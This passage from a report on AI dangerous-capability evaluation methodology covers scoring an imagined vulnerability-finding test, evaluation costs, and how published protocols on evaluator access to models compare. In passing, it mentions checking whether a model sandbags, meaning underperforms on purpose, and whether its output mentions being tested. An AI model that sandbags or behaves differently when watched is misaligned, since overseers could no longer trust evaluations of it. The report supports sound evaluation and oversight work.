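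The 10% score is useful only for comparison with other results from the same test format. It should not be the headline result, because the criminals in the threat scenario would not cut off their own instructions or accept refusals.

Nor should it be 40%, because the 28% is the better estimate. It comes from a method the team fixed in advance and tasks the model had never seen. The 40% comes from the programs the team used to choose its method, and the model may have remembered some of them. The lower score does not prove that tuning or memory inflated the 40%, which is still inside the interval. The new programs may be harder, or the lower score may be bad luck, since a gap of six tasks would arise by chance about one time in five even if the model were equally good at both sets.

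A fair headline would be: "Without safeguards, and with up to 50 million tokens per program, the model found the flaw in 14 of 50 unfamiliar programs (28%, 95% interval 17% to 42%) and reported a flaw in 10 of 50 programs that had none." Under the rule agreed at the start, the developer must keep the stricter safeguards. The original result of 5 in 50 would not have been low enough to relax them either, because its interval reaches about 21%.

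The rest of the report should let another team repeat the test and judge its weaknesses. It should give the definition of the ability, the threat, the results of the easy tasks, the scores at each budget, the settings the team rejected and any departures from the registered plan. NAAIMES also advises keeping full logs and stating who hosted the model, whether safeguards were on, and whether the model's output mentioned being tested. Because a full account could help an attacker, the team may have to share some details only with the developer and the government.

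### What it would cost

In this example, computing costs $150 for the three rounds with the small budget and $1,500 for the three with the large budget. Writing the programs costs far more. If each takes a specialist two days at $100 an hour, 50 of them cost $80,000. The flawless versions add little to that cost because the specialists already know what to repair.

To narrow the interval to about five points either side of 28%, the team would need around 310 programs, which would cost nearly $500,000 to write. The team also couldn't keep reusing them, because a program is no longer unseen once someone has tuned a method on it.

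Testing a model on longer tasks costs much more. In software and hacking tests, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person an hour uses millions of tokens, and one that takes a week uses billions. At the prices above, a billion tokens cost $200, so one attempt at each of 50 week-long tasks would cost at least $10,000.

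A team with little money should begin with the easy tasks. In the example, five short runs revealed the two obstacles that had hidden seven successes. NAAIMES also recommends small trial runs before a full one, but it does not say which of its other recommendations a poorly funded evaluator should put first.

### How existing proposals compare

Several published proposals cover parts of this design. The AI Security Institute summarised its elicitation checklist in July 2025. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a six-phase protocol for planning, registering and reporting an evaluation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers what developers should give outside evaluators.

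| Proposal | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's checklist, as summarised | A baseline, a pilot study, a chosen type of analysis, data leakage, prompts and tools, repair of glaring failures, reporting of negative results | A stopping rule, a control for false alarms, registration in advance |
| Carro and colleagues | Goals, choice of methods, a time-stamped plan, data collection, analysis, an explanation of every departure from the plan | How to build new tasks, how to use the results in decisions about release |
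| Charnock and colleagues | Access to the model, information about it, and time | Which tests to run and how to interpret them |

The AI Security Institute's checklist would help the imaginary team most during repair and tuning. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, which is reasonable, since nobody can list every useful prompt in advance. But this means two careful teams could follow the checklist and get different scores.

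PREP-Eval is strongest on committing to a plan in advance, where the checklist is weakest. Evaluators complete the first three phases, covering goals, design and plan, before they collect any data. They then register the plan, publicly or privately, and file a final report alongside it. They may depart from the plan if they explain the departures. The protocol also allows repeated cycles, so the team could register twice without breaking the rules. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that there is little theory on how to infer a capability from performance, which is the problem species-fair testing is meant to address. They also consider the protocol unsuitable for very short timelines, which outside evaluators often face.

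According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR had half that time with Claude Mythos 5.1. The imaginary team could write its programs and register its first plan before getting access, but a week would leave little time to read failed attempts and fix what caused them.

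Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model, and the team would need a different one for each kind of check. At the lowest level, evaluators can query a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, read its written reasoning and switch filters off, which is enough for the main test. The middle level also lets evaluators train the model on their own examples, so the team could look for sandbagging with the method that worked best in the auditing game. Only the highest level gives full access to the model's internal activity, which the team would need for methods that change that activity.

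More access can reduce both kinds of error, because evaluators can find hidden abilities and rerun doubtful successes. It also carries risks for the developer. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without refusals to help commit a crime, and details of the safeguards could leak. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs and secure interfaces that keep the model on the developer's own servers. They leave open exactly when a model is dangerous enough to require deeper access. This is a problem because a developer may judge the danger from tests that limited access has weakened.
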